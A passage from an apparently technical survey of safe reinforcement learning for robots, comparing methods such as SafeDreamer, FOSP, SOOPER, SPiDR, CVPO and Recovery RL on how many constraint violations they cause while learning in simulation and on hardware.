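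SafeDreamer learned little in some of the runs with these low totals. Its return was only 0.1 on PointButton1 and about a third of PPO-Lagrangian's on CarGoal1. These runs may understate how well SafeDreamer can perform, since Cao and colleagues reached a return of 20.1 on PointGoal1 with images and a tenth of the steps. SPOWL, the method Latyshev and colleagues proposed, reached a return of 26.9 on that task with 66,500 unsafe steps in training. It took fewer unsafe steps than SafeDreamer on only two of the five tasks, but it learned all five.

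### Random starts and planning time

SafeDreamer collects its first dataset by having the robot act at random, which is harmless in a simulator but risky on a physical robot. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy instead.

Planning also takes a lot of computation. With 500 sequences, 15 steps and six rounds, OSRP makes 45,000 one-step predictions per decision. A graphics processor can handle all 500 sequences at once, but each step depends on the one before it and each round on the last, so 90 predictions have to happen one after another. At the Minitaur's 50 decisions a second, each prediction would have to finish in about 0.2 milliseconds.

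Huang and colleagues ease this by having the robot repeat each action for four steps. That leaves about 0.9 milliseconds per prediction, but the robot can't change its action for 80 milliseconds, which is a long time if it is tipping over. BSRP-Lag replaces the search with a single pass through its policy network, so it is more practical for a fast robot. But it lacks the filter, so nothing checks its actions before the robot carries them out.

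Huang and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation and name deployment on robots as a future direction.

### Successors and a robot arm

Several later methods try to avoid violations during learning by training on stored or generated data. *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a driving policy entirely on recorded trips. A vision-language model, which can interpret pictures and text, gives each recorded scene a safety score between 0 and 1, and the world model learns to predict these scores along with the cost. When the predicted score is low, the learner puts less weight on reward, while a Lagrange multiplier continues to control the cost. The score can reflect dangers that a simple collision cost misses, such as children crossing near a stopped school bus. So far, the method has been tested only in simulated driving.

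*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the idea to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its world model generates video of what would happen after each group of actions. The policy learns from these videos, with a Lagrange multiplier on the cost, so the robot doesn't have to collide with anything while it practises. The policy's safety therefore depends on how accurate the videos are, and even a realistic video may show a robot arm missing a cup that the real arm would hit.

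FOSP, by Cao and colleagues, extends SafeDreamer and has run on a real robot. It first trains a world model and a policy on stored data, then continues training on the robot. During this stage it keeps the old policy unchanged and trains a new one. Both policies propose an action at every step, and FOSP picks one at random, giving a higher probability to the action with the better balance of predicted reward and cost. This lets the old policy take over when the new one proposes an action that looks dangerous.

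The robot was a Franka arm with seven joints, which had to touch a target without touching the obstacles in a 25 cm square. The stored data came from 200 movements that a person had steered by hand. Cao and colleagues then changed the shape of the obstacles, the shape of the target or the number of obstacles, and measured success and collisions over 20 attempts at each stage:

| Stage | Attempts with a collision | Successful attempts |
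|---|---|---|
| Before training on the new task | 50–60% | 20–40% |
| During training | 40–45% | 35–45% |
| After training | 20–30% | 50–65% |

The ranges cover the three new tasks. Training on the robot clearly helped and needed only 40 updates. But a 40% collision rate over 20 attempts means eight collisions, and the finished policies still hit something in at least one attempt out of five. This is far from the near-zero costs in simulation, where FOSP averaged 0.54 per episode.

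Cao and colleagues tested a SafeDreamer policy on the same arm after the same amount of training. In the runs they show, SafeDreamer sometimes hit an obstacle even when it reached the target, while FOSP reached the target without a collision. They give no collision rate for SafeDreamer, so a few selected runs are the only evidence that FOSP was safer on the arm. They describe the task as preliminary and the results as unstable and sensitive to the learning rate. The arm did poorly when something blocked the camera's view, and they expect it to fail if the obstacles and the target swap colours.

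Of the 200 stored movements, 50 touched an obstacle, and the method needs such examples. In simulation, when Cao and colleagues trained on safe data alone, the world model learned that every state has a cost of zero, and the resulting policy earned high rewards but committed many violations. When they used only unsafe data, the policy became too cautious to do the task. Stored data can therefore reduce collisions while a robot is learning, but collecting that data requires some collisions, which a person steering the arm can make gentle.

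## SOOPER: model-based learning on hardware from a cautious starting policy

FOSP's robot arm hit an obstacle in at least 40% of its attempts while it was learning. SOOPER, from Wendl, As and colleagues' *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, tries to keep a robot within its cost budget from the first episode. The robot starts with a policy that does the task safely but not very well. It then learns a better policy using a world model, and switches back to the original whenever the new one might exceed the budget. SOOPER doesn't use a Lagrange multiplier while learning on the robot, so it shows how a robot can keep to a cost budget without one.

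### When the starting policy takes over

The starting policy comes from a simulator or from recorded data, and its designers make it more cautious than the task requires. SOOPER's world model is a group of neural networks that predict the next state, the reward and the cost. The spread σ of the networks' predictions indicates how uncertain the predicted outcome of an action is, as with LAMBDA's sampled models.

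Before each step, the new policy proposes an action $a_t$, and SOOPER adds up the cost so far and a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come:

$$\Phi_t = \sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau \;+\; \gamma^t\, Q_C(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $Q_C$ estimates the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the starting policy for the rest of the episode. To make the estimate pessimistic, SOOPER adds $w\lVert\sigma\rVert$ to the cost of every predicted step, where $w$ is a fixed weight. If $\Phi_t$ is below the budget $d$, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the starting policy controls the robot until the episode ends.

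The table follows one episode with a budget of 10. The numbers are invented and ignore discounting.

| Step | Cost so far | Predicted future cost | Added for uncertainty | Sum | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | new policy |
| 80 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | new policy |
| 81 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 | starting policy |

At step 81, the new policy proposes cutting between two obstacles. The sum is over budget, so the starting policy takes over. The switch comes in time because the sum of 8 at step 80 already covered that step's action and everything the starting policy would do afterwards. As long as the estimates are high enough, each approved action leaves the robot a way to finish the episode within budget.

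If later episodes give the model more data from around the gap, the amount added for uncertainty might fall from 5 to 2. The sum would then be 9, and the robot could try the gap. A Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, changes the policy's average behavior instead of stopping a particular action.

### Training in rollouts that end early

SOOPER trains the new policy on imagined rollouts that end when the starting policy would take over. The new policy then receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of the starting policy's return from that point.

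Suppose the starting policy earns a reward of 6 over a whole episode. Heading for the gap earns 3 before the takeover and 4 afterwards, for a total of 7, while a route over open ground earns 9 with no takeover, so the new policy learns to take the open ground. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train it without a separate penalty for cost, because the budget only determines when a rollout ends.

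When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the robot's costs remained high on two simulated tasks because the new policy received no signal that it was causing takeovers. With early endings, takeovers became rarer as training went on.

The new policy also receives a bonus for actions on which the networks disagree. This sends the robot to unfamiliar places, where new data can reduce the uncertainty and so make more actions acceptable. In a simulated cart-pole swing-up task, a moderate bonus gave better results than a very small or very large one.

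### What the guarantee requires

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost is within the budget in every training episode. The Lagrangian methods have no such guarantee during learning. Because the guarantee limits only the expected cost, single episodes can still go far over budget.

A second theorem bounds the *cumulative regret*, the total return the robot loses during training compared with the best safe policy. This regret grows no faster than $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ episodes, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the robot's dynamics. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough with $N$, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

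Both results need a safe starting policy. An engineer can partly check this by running the policy 20 times from the usual starting position and averaging the cost, although an unsafe policy would cause damage during the test. Both results also assume that in every other state, the starting policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. Twenty runs from the usual position reveal little about what happens when the starting policy takes over at full speed between two obstacles.

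The world model must also be *well calibrated*, meaning that the true next state always lies within the error band around the model's prediction. A robot can check this against its own measurements, and engineers can widen the bands if too many measurements fall outside. However, the robot can only check places it has visited, and the bands matter most in places it hasn't. In practice, SOOPER uses the spread of its neural networks' predictions as the band. Wendl and colleagues found this reliable in their experiments, but there is no proof that these bands are well calibrated.

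Finally, the proof requires that a small change in the state or action cause only a proportionately small change in the robot's motion, reward and cost, and the designer must know the limits on these changes. Test drives cannot confirm this for every state. A wheel that suddenly loses its grip may break the assumption, and any cost that jumps from zero when the robot touches something does break it. The proof also assumes Gaussian noise in the motion, which engineers can estimate from repeated runs. The Gaussian assumption seems to matter less in practice, since SOOPER stayed within budget in simulation when Wendl and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1.

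### The race car

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tires without hitting them. It is hard to control at speed because both its response and the motion-capture system that tracks it have delays.

At each step, the cost is

$$c_t = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathbf{1}[\text{car within the radius of tire } i]\;E_t \;+\; \mathbf{1}[\text{car outside the arena}]$$

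where $E_t$ is the car's kinetic energy. Hitting a tire at 2 m/s therefore costs four times as much per step as touching it at 1 m/s. This reflects damage better than a count of unsafe steps would, but it means that a low cost can include some gentle contacts.

Wendl and colleagues trained the starting policy in a simulator based on the physics of the car, then continued training on the real car with SOOPER. They did this five times with different random seeds. By the end, the car earned about twice the reward of its starting policy, and its measured cost stayed within the budget throughout learning.

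A repeat of the experiment, also with five seeds, started from a policy trained on recorded data. The data were 25,000 real transitions, about ten minutes of driving, and the training used a Lagrange multiplier and penalties for uncertainty. SOOPER again improved the policy and stayed within budget. This version still depended on a simulator, because the simulator-trained policy was driving the car when the data were collected.

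These runs are direct evidence that a robot can improve on hardware while keeping to a cost budget. Wendl and colleagues report the average cost after each round of training, but not how many times the car hit tires or how many steps it took while learning, so the total number of violations is unknown. They compare the car with its own starting policy, and the project page for *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* adds an unsafe baseline. Neither comparison includes a Lagrangian method trained on the same car, so the size of SOOPER's advantage over Lagrangian methods on hardware is also unknown.

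### Comparisons in simulation

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three alternatives on five simulated tasks, giving every method the same starting policy. Primal-Dual is a Lagrangian method with an ordinary multiplier. CRPO trains the policy to reduce cost when the estimated cost is over budget and to increase reward otherwise. Like SOOPER, SAILR hands control to a safe policy, but its designers set the penalty for a takeover by hand.

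The starting policies came from simulations with slightly wrong physics, such as a pole of the wrong length, and training continued with the correct physics. The main measure was the highest average cost at any point in training, which is stricter than a violation rate because later improvement can't offset a bad phase.

SOOPER stayed within budget on all five tasks and improved on the starting policy at least as much as every other method that did so. It also outperformed the alternatives on PointGoal1, where the starting policy was learned from 2 million recorded transitions. In a test with camera images, SOOPER was the only method that met the constraint throughout learning, according to the project page. Starting from a safe policy was evidently not enough to keep the other methods within the constraint. Before a plain multiplier has risen from zero, optimizing for reward can pull the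 policy away from its safe behaviour.

The starting policy also speeds up learning. In one test, the robot had to reach a goal half the usual size. Policies trained from scratch failed to learn this task in 200 episodes, even with a safe policy to fall back on. A robot that began with the trained policy and used emergency braking as its fallback stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

The takeover rule can also work with other learners. When Wendl and colleagues combined it with CRPO, the robot remained safe but learned more slowly and earned less reward than with SOOPER. A Lagrangian method could use the rule in the same way, with the multiplier shaping the policy and the takeover protecting the robot.

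### From LAMBDA to SOOPER

LAMBDA planned with a pessimistic view of cost but had no protection while its world model was untrained. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by splitting learning into two phases. The robot first explores where its models disagree, using only policies that every model predicts to be safe, and then pursues reward under the same restriction. On two simple simulated tasks, ActSafe incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration, while a version without pessimism was unsafe. On Safety Gym tasks with camera images, it had far lower costs than LAMBDA and slightly lower reward. But those runs began with 200,000 steps of data collection without a penalty for unsafe behaviour, which would take almost an hour of driving at the race car's pace. SOOPER replaces this warm-up with a safe starting policy and merges the two phases, so the robot works on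 its task from the beginning.

### Moving the violations into a simulator

For its simulated comparisons, SOOPER's starting policies came from SPiDR, a method for training a policy entirely in simulation so that it is safe the first time it runs on a robot. Sample efficiency matters less at this stage. *SPiDR* (Qu et al., 2025) reports that training took under an hour on one graphics card with either 5 million steps of SAC or 200 million of PPO. At a violation rate of 0.025, 200 million steps would include 5 million unsafe ones, but none would damage anything because they happen in a simulator. An on-policy method such as PPO is therefore a reasonable choice here, even if it needs many more steps.

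The difficulty is that a simulator is never exactly right. The usual remedy is *domain randomization*, which trains the policy in many versions of the simulator with different friction, mass or motor strength. SPiDR adds a cost wherever these versions disagree about what happens next:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + w \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j})$$

The sum runs over the components $j$ of the next state, such as position and speed, and each variance is taken across $n$ versions of the simulator. Suppose $w$ is 45. If the versions predict nearly the same result for a slow turn, with a total variance of 0.001, the added cost is 0.045. For a fast turn with a total variance of 0.02, the added cost is 0.9, almost as much as for an unsafe step, even if no version predicts a collision.

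As and colleagues tested the policies on a race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, without further training. For the Go1, each step in which any joint went beyond 75% of its limit had a cost of 1, because extreme positions can make its legs hit each other. With ordinary domain randomization, both robots stayed within the cost budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality. With SPiDR, both stayed within it in reality, over five trials per policy for the car and ten for the Go1. SPiDR also worked on the Go1 with PPO instead of SAC.

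Simpler remedies did not work. When As and colleagues set the cost limit to zero in training, the real car's cost fell but was still too high, partly because the learner could not find a policy that met the limit. In a simulated version of the task, they widened the range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still broke the constraint when transferred to a more realistic simulator.

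Like LAMBDA's five sampled models, SPiDR's versions of the simulator can all contain the same error. The safety proof therefore assumes that the real robot behaves much like the simulated ones. In one test, the training simulator left out the forces on the car's tires, and SPiDR was still the only method to stay within budget. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that disagreement among the simulators will reveal every missing effect.

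If the simulator is too inaccurate, the robot's first real run may be unsafe. SOOPER would have the same problem, since its takeover would hand control to a policy that can't keep the robot safe. If the policy is too cautious, it earns less reward because it avoids actions that are harmless in reality but uncertain in simulation. Only real experience can show that these actions are safe. SOOPER can recover some of the lost reward by learning on the robot.

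The weight $w$ must also suit the real robot. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value and lowering it between hardware trials until the measured cost is close to the budget. This keeps the tuning safe if the first value is large enough, which an engineer has to judge from what they know about the simulator.

### World models on robots without a cost limit

Robots had learned with world models before SOOPER. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) trained four robots in the real world using Dreamer, the algorithm that LAMBDA and SafeDreamer build on. The training used no simulator, demonstrations or cost constraint.

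One of the four was the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that began on its back. It rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour, or about 72,000 time steps at 20 commands a second. In the same time, SAC learned to roll over but not to stand, and people had to free the robot when its legs locked together. The comparison used one run of each method.

Falling was part of the task. The reward encouraged the robot to get upright before it walked, and after an hour the researchers knocked it over with a pole so that it would learn to recover. It adapted within ten minutes. They did protect the motors by filtering out rapid changes in the commands, and moved the robot by hand when it reached the edge of its training area.

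*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) places DayDreamer alongside larger systems such as V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos, which are part of a move towards models trained on large amounts of data and used for many tasks. Other researchers have kept to smaller models and added safety constraints. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires a policy to meet its budget under every sampled model, much as LAMBDA plans with the highest of its five cost estimates. The method limits how uncertain the robot's behaviour may be instead of adding an exploration bonus, and the paper reports safe learning in simulation and on a real robot.

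## Do fewer training steps mean fewer violations?

SOOPER keeps its race car within budget by switching to a cautious policy. The Lagrangian methods have no such fallback, so the case for training them on real robots rests mainly on sample efficiency. The argument runs as follows:

1. The method learns the task in fewer steps than an on-policy method.
2. Its violation rate while learning is no higher.
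3. It therefore has fewer violations in total.

The arithmetic is sound, and simulated comparisons mostly support the claim that off-policy methods need fewer training steps. The claim about their violation rate is weaker. According to Li and colleagues, off-policy methods may violate the constraint more often while gathering data because their cost critics underestimate danger and their exploration usually ignores cost. An on-policy method applies the budget to the same policy that gathers the data, which helps explain why most constrained methods are still on-policy.

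### The break-even condition

A higher violation rate doesn't defeat the argument by itself. Suppose method A trains for $N_A$ steps at a violation rate of $v_A$, and method B for $N_B$ steps at $v_B$. Then A has fewer violations in total when

$$v_A N_A < v_B N_B, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{v_A}{v_B} < \frac{N_B}{N_A}$$

A method that trains in one tenth of the steps has fewer total violations as long as its violation rate per step is less than ten times as high. LAMBDA was well within this limit on PointGoal1, where it used a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's steps and its violation rate was probably no more than a third higher.

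The condition covers one training run, but a robot may also have violations while people tune the method or collect data for it. A fuller count is

$$\text{total} = V_{\text{data}} + K\,v\,N$$

where $V_{\text{data}}$ is the number of violations in any data collected beforehand and $K$ is the number of full runs on the robot, including failed ones. Suppose a method needs a tenth of the steps at twice the rate, but takes five runs to get right. Its total is 0.1 × 2 × 5 = 1 times that of a slower method that works the first time, so the advantage has gone even before counting the data.

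### Three ways to count

Researchers can compare two methods after the same number of steps, when they reach the same return, or by plotting return against the violations accumulated so far. In this invented example, the fast method trains for 1 million steps and the slow one for 10 million:

| Steps | Fast: return | Fast: violations so far | Slow: return | Slow: violations so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
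| 250,000 | 4 | 15,000 | 1 | 4,000 |
| 500,000 | 12 | 24,000 | 3 | 8,000 |
| 1 million | 18 | 30,000 | 5 | 12,000 |
| 2 million | | | 8 | 22,000 |
| 5 million | | | 12 | 50,000 |
| 10 million | | | 18 | 90,000 |

The slow method looks safer when both have trained for 1 million steps, with 12,000 violations to the fast method's 30,000. But the fast method looks safer when the two are compared at the same return. At a return of 12, it has 24,000 violations and the slow method has 50,000.

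Which method gives the higher return depends on how many violations the robot's owner can tolerate. At 15,000 violations, the slow method gets a return of about 6 and the fast one about 4. At 24,000, the slow method gets about 8 and the fast one about 12. The curves of return against violations cross at roughly 18,000 violations.

Comparing methods after the same number of training steps is the simplest approach, but the results are easily misread because the slower method may be only partly trained. When Liu and colleagues compared their off-policy method, SGPC, with two on-policy methods, the on-policy methods were still improving on several tasks when training ended.

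In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) compare methods at equal return on simulated legged robots. Their measure, "falls-to-success", is the number of falls before the average reward over a recent stretch of training reaches a threshold and stays there. They use seven thresholds per task because a single one could favour one method, as a return of 5 favours the slow method in the table. They also report how many runs reach each threshold, because a robot that never learns to walk has no falls-to-success value.

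### Constrained variational policy optimization

Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) plotted return against accumulated cost in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and their results strongly support the sample-efficiency argument. They define a method as sample-efficient if it reaches a given reward with both few steps and few violations.

Their algorithm, CVPO, learns reward and cost critics from a replay buffer, as SAC-Lagrangian does, but it updates the policy in two stages. First, it samples several actions for each stored state and gives each one a new probability:

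$$q(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_R(s,a) - \lambda\,Q_C(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

CVPO raises the probability of actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost, and η limits how far the new probabilities can move from the old ones. For each batch, CVPO finds λ and η by solving a convex optimization problem, so any local solution is also the best overall. It then trains the policy network to match the new probabilities while capping how much the policy can change.

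Suppose a robot takes a short route and a long route equally often. The short route has a predicted reward of 12 and a predicted cost of 30, while the long route has a predicted reward of 10 and a predicted cost of 10. The average cost is 20, which exceeds a budget of 15. Taking the short route a quarter of the time would reduce the average to 15. If η is 1, a multiplier of 0.155 produces those probabilities, and CVPO finds it immediately. A plain multiplier would approach that value gradually over many batches, while the robot stayed over budget.

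CVPO's correction works only if the critic predicts costs accurately. If the critic predicts 15 for the short route instead of 30, the estimated average is 12.5 and CVPO makes no correction. Liu, Cen and colleagues describe better estimation of future violations as an important open problem.

CVPO was tested on five simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. In four tasks, a Point or Car robot had to reach goals or press buttons without hitting obstacles. In the fifth, the Car had to circle inside a safe zone. The off-policy baselines were SAC and two similar algorithms, DDPG and TD3, each with a PID multiplier. The on-policy baselines were PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization.

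CVPO met the constraint better than the off-policy baselines while keeping a high reward. Its reward was about the same as that of TRPO trained without a constraint. It reached the same reward as the baselines with 100 to 1,000 times fewer accumulated violations. Liu and colleagues say the reduction of up to a thousandfold is relative to on-policy methods, which needed far more steps to converge.

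Even a hundredfold reduction in violations is large enough for the argument to tolerate considerable error. But that figure combines the saving in steps with any change in the violation rate, and the two aren't reported separately. A method could achieve the same reduction with a hundredth of the steps at the same rate per step, or with a twenty-fifth of the steps at a quarter of the rate.

The tasks were also easier than the standard Safety Gym versions. To speed up training, the researchers shortened the episodes and fixed the positions of the goal buttons and obstacles in the goal task, whereas Safety Gym randomizes its layouts. A robot can learn a fixed layout with fewer collisions, so the same ratio may not hold in a cluttered room that changes from day to day.

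Their results are less encouraging for ordinary off-policy Lagrangian methods. Even in the last 20% of training, well after the early mistakes, SAC, TD3 and DDPG with multipliers met the constraint less well than the on-policy baselines. CVPO did much better, with a cost below the limit in at least three quarters of the measurements.

### SAC-Lagrangian on a surgical robot

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trained SAC with a Lagrange multiplier as a baseline on a physical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical machine with expensive, delicate arms. Cables move the arms somewhat imprecisely, so the robot can't just repeat a memorised movement. It had to use images from an overhead camera to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles.

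An episode ended as soon as the robot broke the constraint, so each episode adds at most one violation to the study's count. The cost critic predicted the discounted probability of a future violation, and the multiplier rose when this exceeded a limit. On the surgical robot, the limit was 0.05 and the discount factor was 0.55. These values make the constraint very short-sighted. A certain collision five steps ahead counts as $0.55^5 = 0.050$, right at the limit, and one six steps ahead counts as 0.028, well below it.

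Recovery RL adds a second policy that steers the robot away from danger when the critic predicts too much risk. The paper that proposes it compares the methods by the ratio of successes to violations during training, adding 1 to both numbers to avoid dividing by zero.

In six simulated tasks with ten seeds each, the comparison methods, including SAC-Lagrangian, tended to succeed about as often as Recovery RL but with many more violations. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and about three times on the surgical robot, with three runs per method. SAC-Lagrangian generally had fewer successes and more violations than Recovery RL there, and also in another task on the robot, in which the arm had to stay out of an invisible zone. Thananjeyan and colleagues plot the success and violation counts as curves but give no totals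 in the text.

A ratio also doesn't show how many violations occurred. A robot with 9 successes and 1 violation scores 10/2 = 5, and so does one with 499 successes and 99 violations. That difference matters a great deal if the robot's arm is fragile.

All the methods in the study use SAC to learn the task, so the choice between off-policy and on-policy learning cannot explain the differences between them. Learners with similar access to past experience can still differ several-fold in how often they cause damage, so sample efficiency does not fully determine the damage rate. Since the study has no on-policy method, it can't show whether SAC-Lagrangian had fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian would have had on the same arm.

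Thananjeyan and colleagues also found that the multiplier's starting value strongly affected performance, and their best values ranged from 10 to 5,000 across tasks. This weakens the argument that learning the multiplier removes the need to search for the right penalty weight on the robot.

### When violations happen early

Robots tend to break constraints when they explore new states or actions, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes for reinforcement learning in general. If most violations happen early in training, stopping sooner may prevent very few of them.

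Suppose two methods each need 2,000 collisions to learn where the obstacles are and never hit anything afterwards. One trains for 100,000 steps and the other for 1 million. The faster method has 0.02 violations per step and the slower one 0.002, but both have 2,000 in total. This is the break-even point, where a tenfold higher rate cancels a tenfold reduction in steps. The total here depends on how many collisions a method needs to learn from, and training for fewer steps doesn't necessarily reduce that number.

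Replay may reduce that number, because the learner can train on the same collision many times. In Kim and Oh's simulations of a Point robot, using more stored data in each update cut total violations by up to two thirds. But a method that learns faster can still violate constraints more. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for constrained methods, measures how early a method earns a high reward and how far it exceeds the cost budget over all of training. P3O, a relative of PPO that penalises cost above the budget, learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks, but it had the most cumulative violation on all but one task. On a task that limits a humanoid robot's speed, P3O's average overshoot was larger than the budget itself.

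*CRAX* also found that the timing of violations depends on the task, so no single early share applies to every robot.

Early violations can also do harm by making the learner too timid. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, show this in a small grid world where an agent must cross an island without stepping into the water, which brings a penalty and ends the episode. After some early failures, an off-policy learner gave low values to nearly every square and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. It soon stopped committing violations but never finished the task, so comparing violations at equal steps would make it look better than it was. When the researchers gave the agent the distance to the nearest water, it learned to tell risky squares from safe ones and reached the goal.

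Some researchers try to prevent early violations altogether. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) develops an off-policy method for this purpose, on the grounds that violations during training limit the use of multiplier methods on physical systems. Some multiplier methods guarantee safety, but they either work only for particular kinds of policy or solve a relaxed version of the problem, which reduces reward somewhat.

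### How many unsafe examples a robot needs

A cost critic that has never seen a violation has little basis for predicting one. FOSP's world model had this problem when it trained on safe data alone and learned that every state has a cost of zero. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore gave every method with a safety critic, including SAC-Lagrangian, a set of stored examples before training:

| Task | Stored transitions | With an unsafe state | Share |
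|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 (simulated) | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 (simulated) | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze (simulated) | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Maze from images (simulated) | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Lifting a block (simulated) | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm (simulated) | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Surgical robot, avoiding obstacles | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

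The surgical robot data came from placing the arm at random positions and guiding it towards the nearest obstacle. The 649 unsafe transitions in this data happened on real hardware, but the training violation curves don't include them. In the fuller count above, they belong in $V_{\text{data}}$.

The violations staged to collect examples probably did less damage than the same number of accidents during learning would have, because a person can choose a slow speed and a soft obstacle, whereas a learning robot hits things at whatever speed it is moving. Far fewer staged violations may also be enough. On the block-lifting task, Recovery RL did far worse without the stored examples, but it worked well with 1,000 transitions instead of 20,000. If the smaller set had the same share of unsafe states, it contained only about 18 of them.

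Mani and colleagues instead try to learn more from each violation. They train a network to predict how many steps separate a state from the next unsafe one. If a robotic hand drops a pen at step 20, the state at step 19 gets the label 1 and the state at step 15 gets the label 5. One drop therefore labels many states. The policy receives the network's prediction as an extra input. They train the network on a buffer of past episodes, even when the policy learns on-policy.

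They counted every pen that a simulated hand dropped during training, with four on-policy algorithms:

| Algorithm | Drops | Final return | Drops with the extra network | Final return with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimization | 6,667 | 4,154 | 4,797 | 7,176 |
| TRPO with a PID multiplier | 6,629 | 4,809 | 5,311 | 5,963 |
| Saute RL | 9,100 | 3,831 | 6,316 | 4,094 |
| CRPO | 5,752 | 7,893 | 4,626 | 8,800 |

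The extra network reduced drops by 20% to 31% and raised every return. A version that learned only from the current policy's data also helped, but less. Comparing these two versions gives cleaner evidence for reusing old data than comparing SAC with PPO, which differ in many other ways. Even the best result involved more than 4,600 dropped pens.

The size of an improvement also depends on whether researchers count all violations or only those above the budget. With constrained policy optimization on PointGoal1, the extra network lowered the violation rate from 0.0161 to 0.0149, a 7% reduction in unsafe steps. Mani and colleagues report a reduction of about 20%, which matches the drop in the rate above the budget of 0.01, from 0.0061 to 0.0049.

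When trained for 2 million steps on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, CVPO was much more sample-efficient than the on-policy methods. Conservative safety critics, an off-policy method that rejects actions with a high predicted risk, met the constraint better than CVPO but performed worse on the task.

### Extra updates and tight limits

Off-policy learners often save training steps by making more updates with the data they have. The extra updates give the actor more chances to exploit errors in the cost critic. In the experiments with CAL, they raised the rewards of the other off-policy methods but did not help them stay within the cost budget.

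The problem matters most when the robot's owner wants very few violations. Liu and colleagues repeated some of their SGPC experiments with cost limits of 5 and 15 instead of 25. The costs of the off-policy Lagrangian baselines tended to swing further around the limit, while SGPC stayed near or below it more consistently. An error of 5 in a cost estimate is a fifth of a limit of 25 but all of a limit of 5, so a critic that is accurate enough for a benchmark may be too inaccurate for a robot that should almost never fall.

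None of these results includes the violation total at different numbers of updates, so an engineer can't yet tell when cutting another thousand training steps would cause more violations than it prevents.

### Far fewer falls in the same number of steps

Daneshmand and colleagues cut falls by lowering the violation rate instead of the number of steps. Their method uses PPO, and a separate recovery controller takes over when the robot tilts too far or its body is at the wrong height. The region in which the policy may act grows during training. PPO's update normally assumes that the current policy chose every action, so they apply it only to the steps that the policy controlled. They also train the policy to copy the controller's actions, but only from successful recoveries.

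Each method trained for 8 million steps on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, and for 16 million on a simulated Unitree Go1. Over ten seeds per robot, the new method had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than PPO on HalfCheetah, Ant and Go1, with a final reward at least as high. Both methods trained for the same number of steps on each robot, so the whole reduction came from fewer falls per step. A method that fell as often per step as PPO would have to train in less than a twentieth of the steps to match even the smallest of these reductions.

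On Ant, 8.7% of the recovery controller's interventions ended in a fall, more than 40 times the share on HalfCheetah. The new method still reached the main reward threshold in all ten runs, while the five comparison methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, never reached it.

These counts assume that a recovery controller already exists. Daneshmand and colleagues trained theirs beforehand with SAC, which would add more falls if done on a physical robot. They don't claim that training from scratch this way is practical on hardware. At 50 decisions a second, 8 million steps would take 44 hours of continuous movement and 16 million would take 89. Sample efficiency still matters for a robot that rarely falls, because its motors wear out and somebody has to watch it.

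### Severe and mild accidents

All these counts weight violations equally, regardless of severity. Suppose a mild fall takes a minute to deal with and a severe one takes four hours to repair. A fast learner with 20 mild falls and 2 severe ones then needs 20 + 480 = 500 minutes of work, while a slow learner with 200 mild falls needs 200 minutes. The fast learner has about a ninth as many falls but needs two and a half times as much work.

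A robot that learns quickly may fall harder, because it reaches high speeds sooner and impact energy grows with the square of speed. In Bohlinger and colleagues' office experiment, the robot trained with CrossQ fell about a third as often as the one trained with SAC but learned to walk at a much higher speed. The fall counts don't show how hard either robot landed.

Mani and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores degrees of harm, and say that most safe reinforcement learning methods have difficulty capturing them. SOOPER's race car is an exception, since its cost for touching a tire rises with the car's kinetic energy. The same break-even condition applies to such a cost if $v$ is the average damage per step. A method that needs a tenth of the steps loses its advantage once it does ten times as much damage per step, even if it has fewer accidents.
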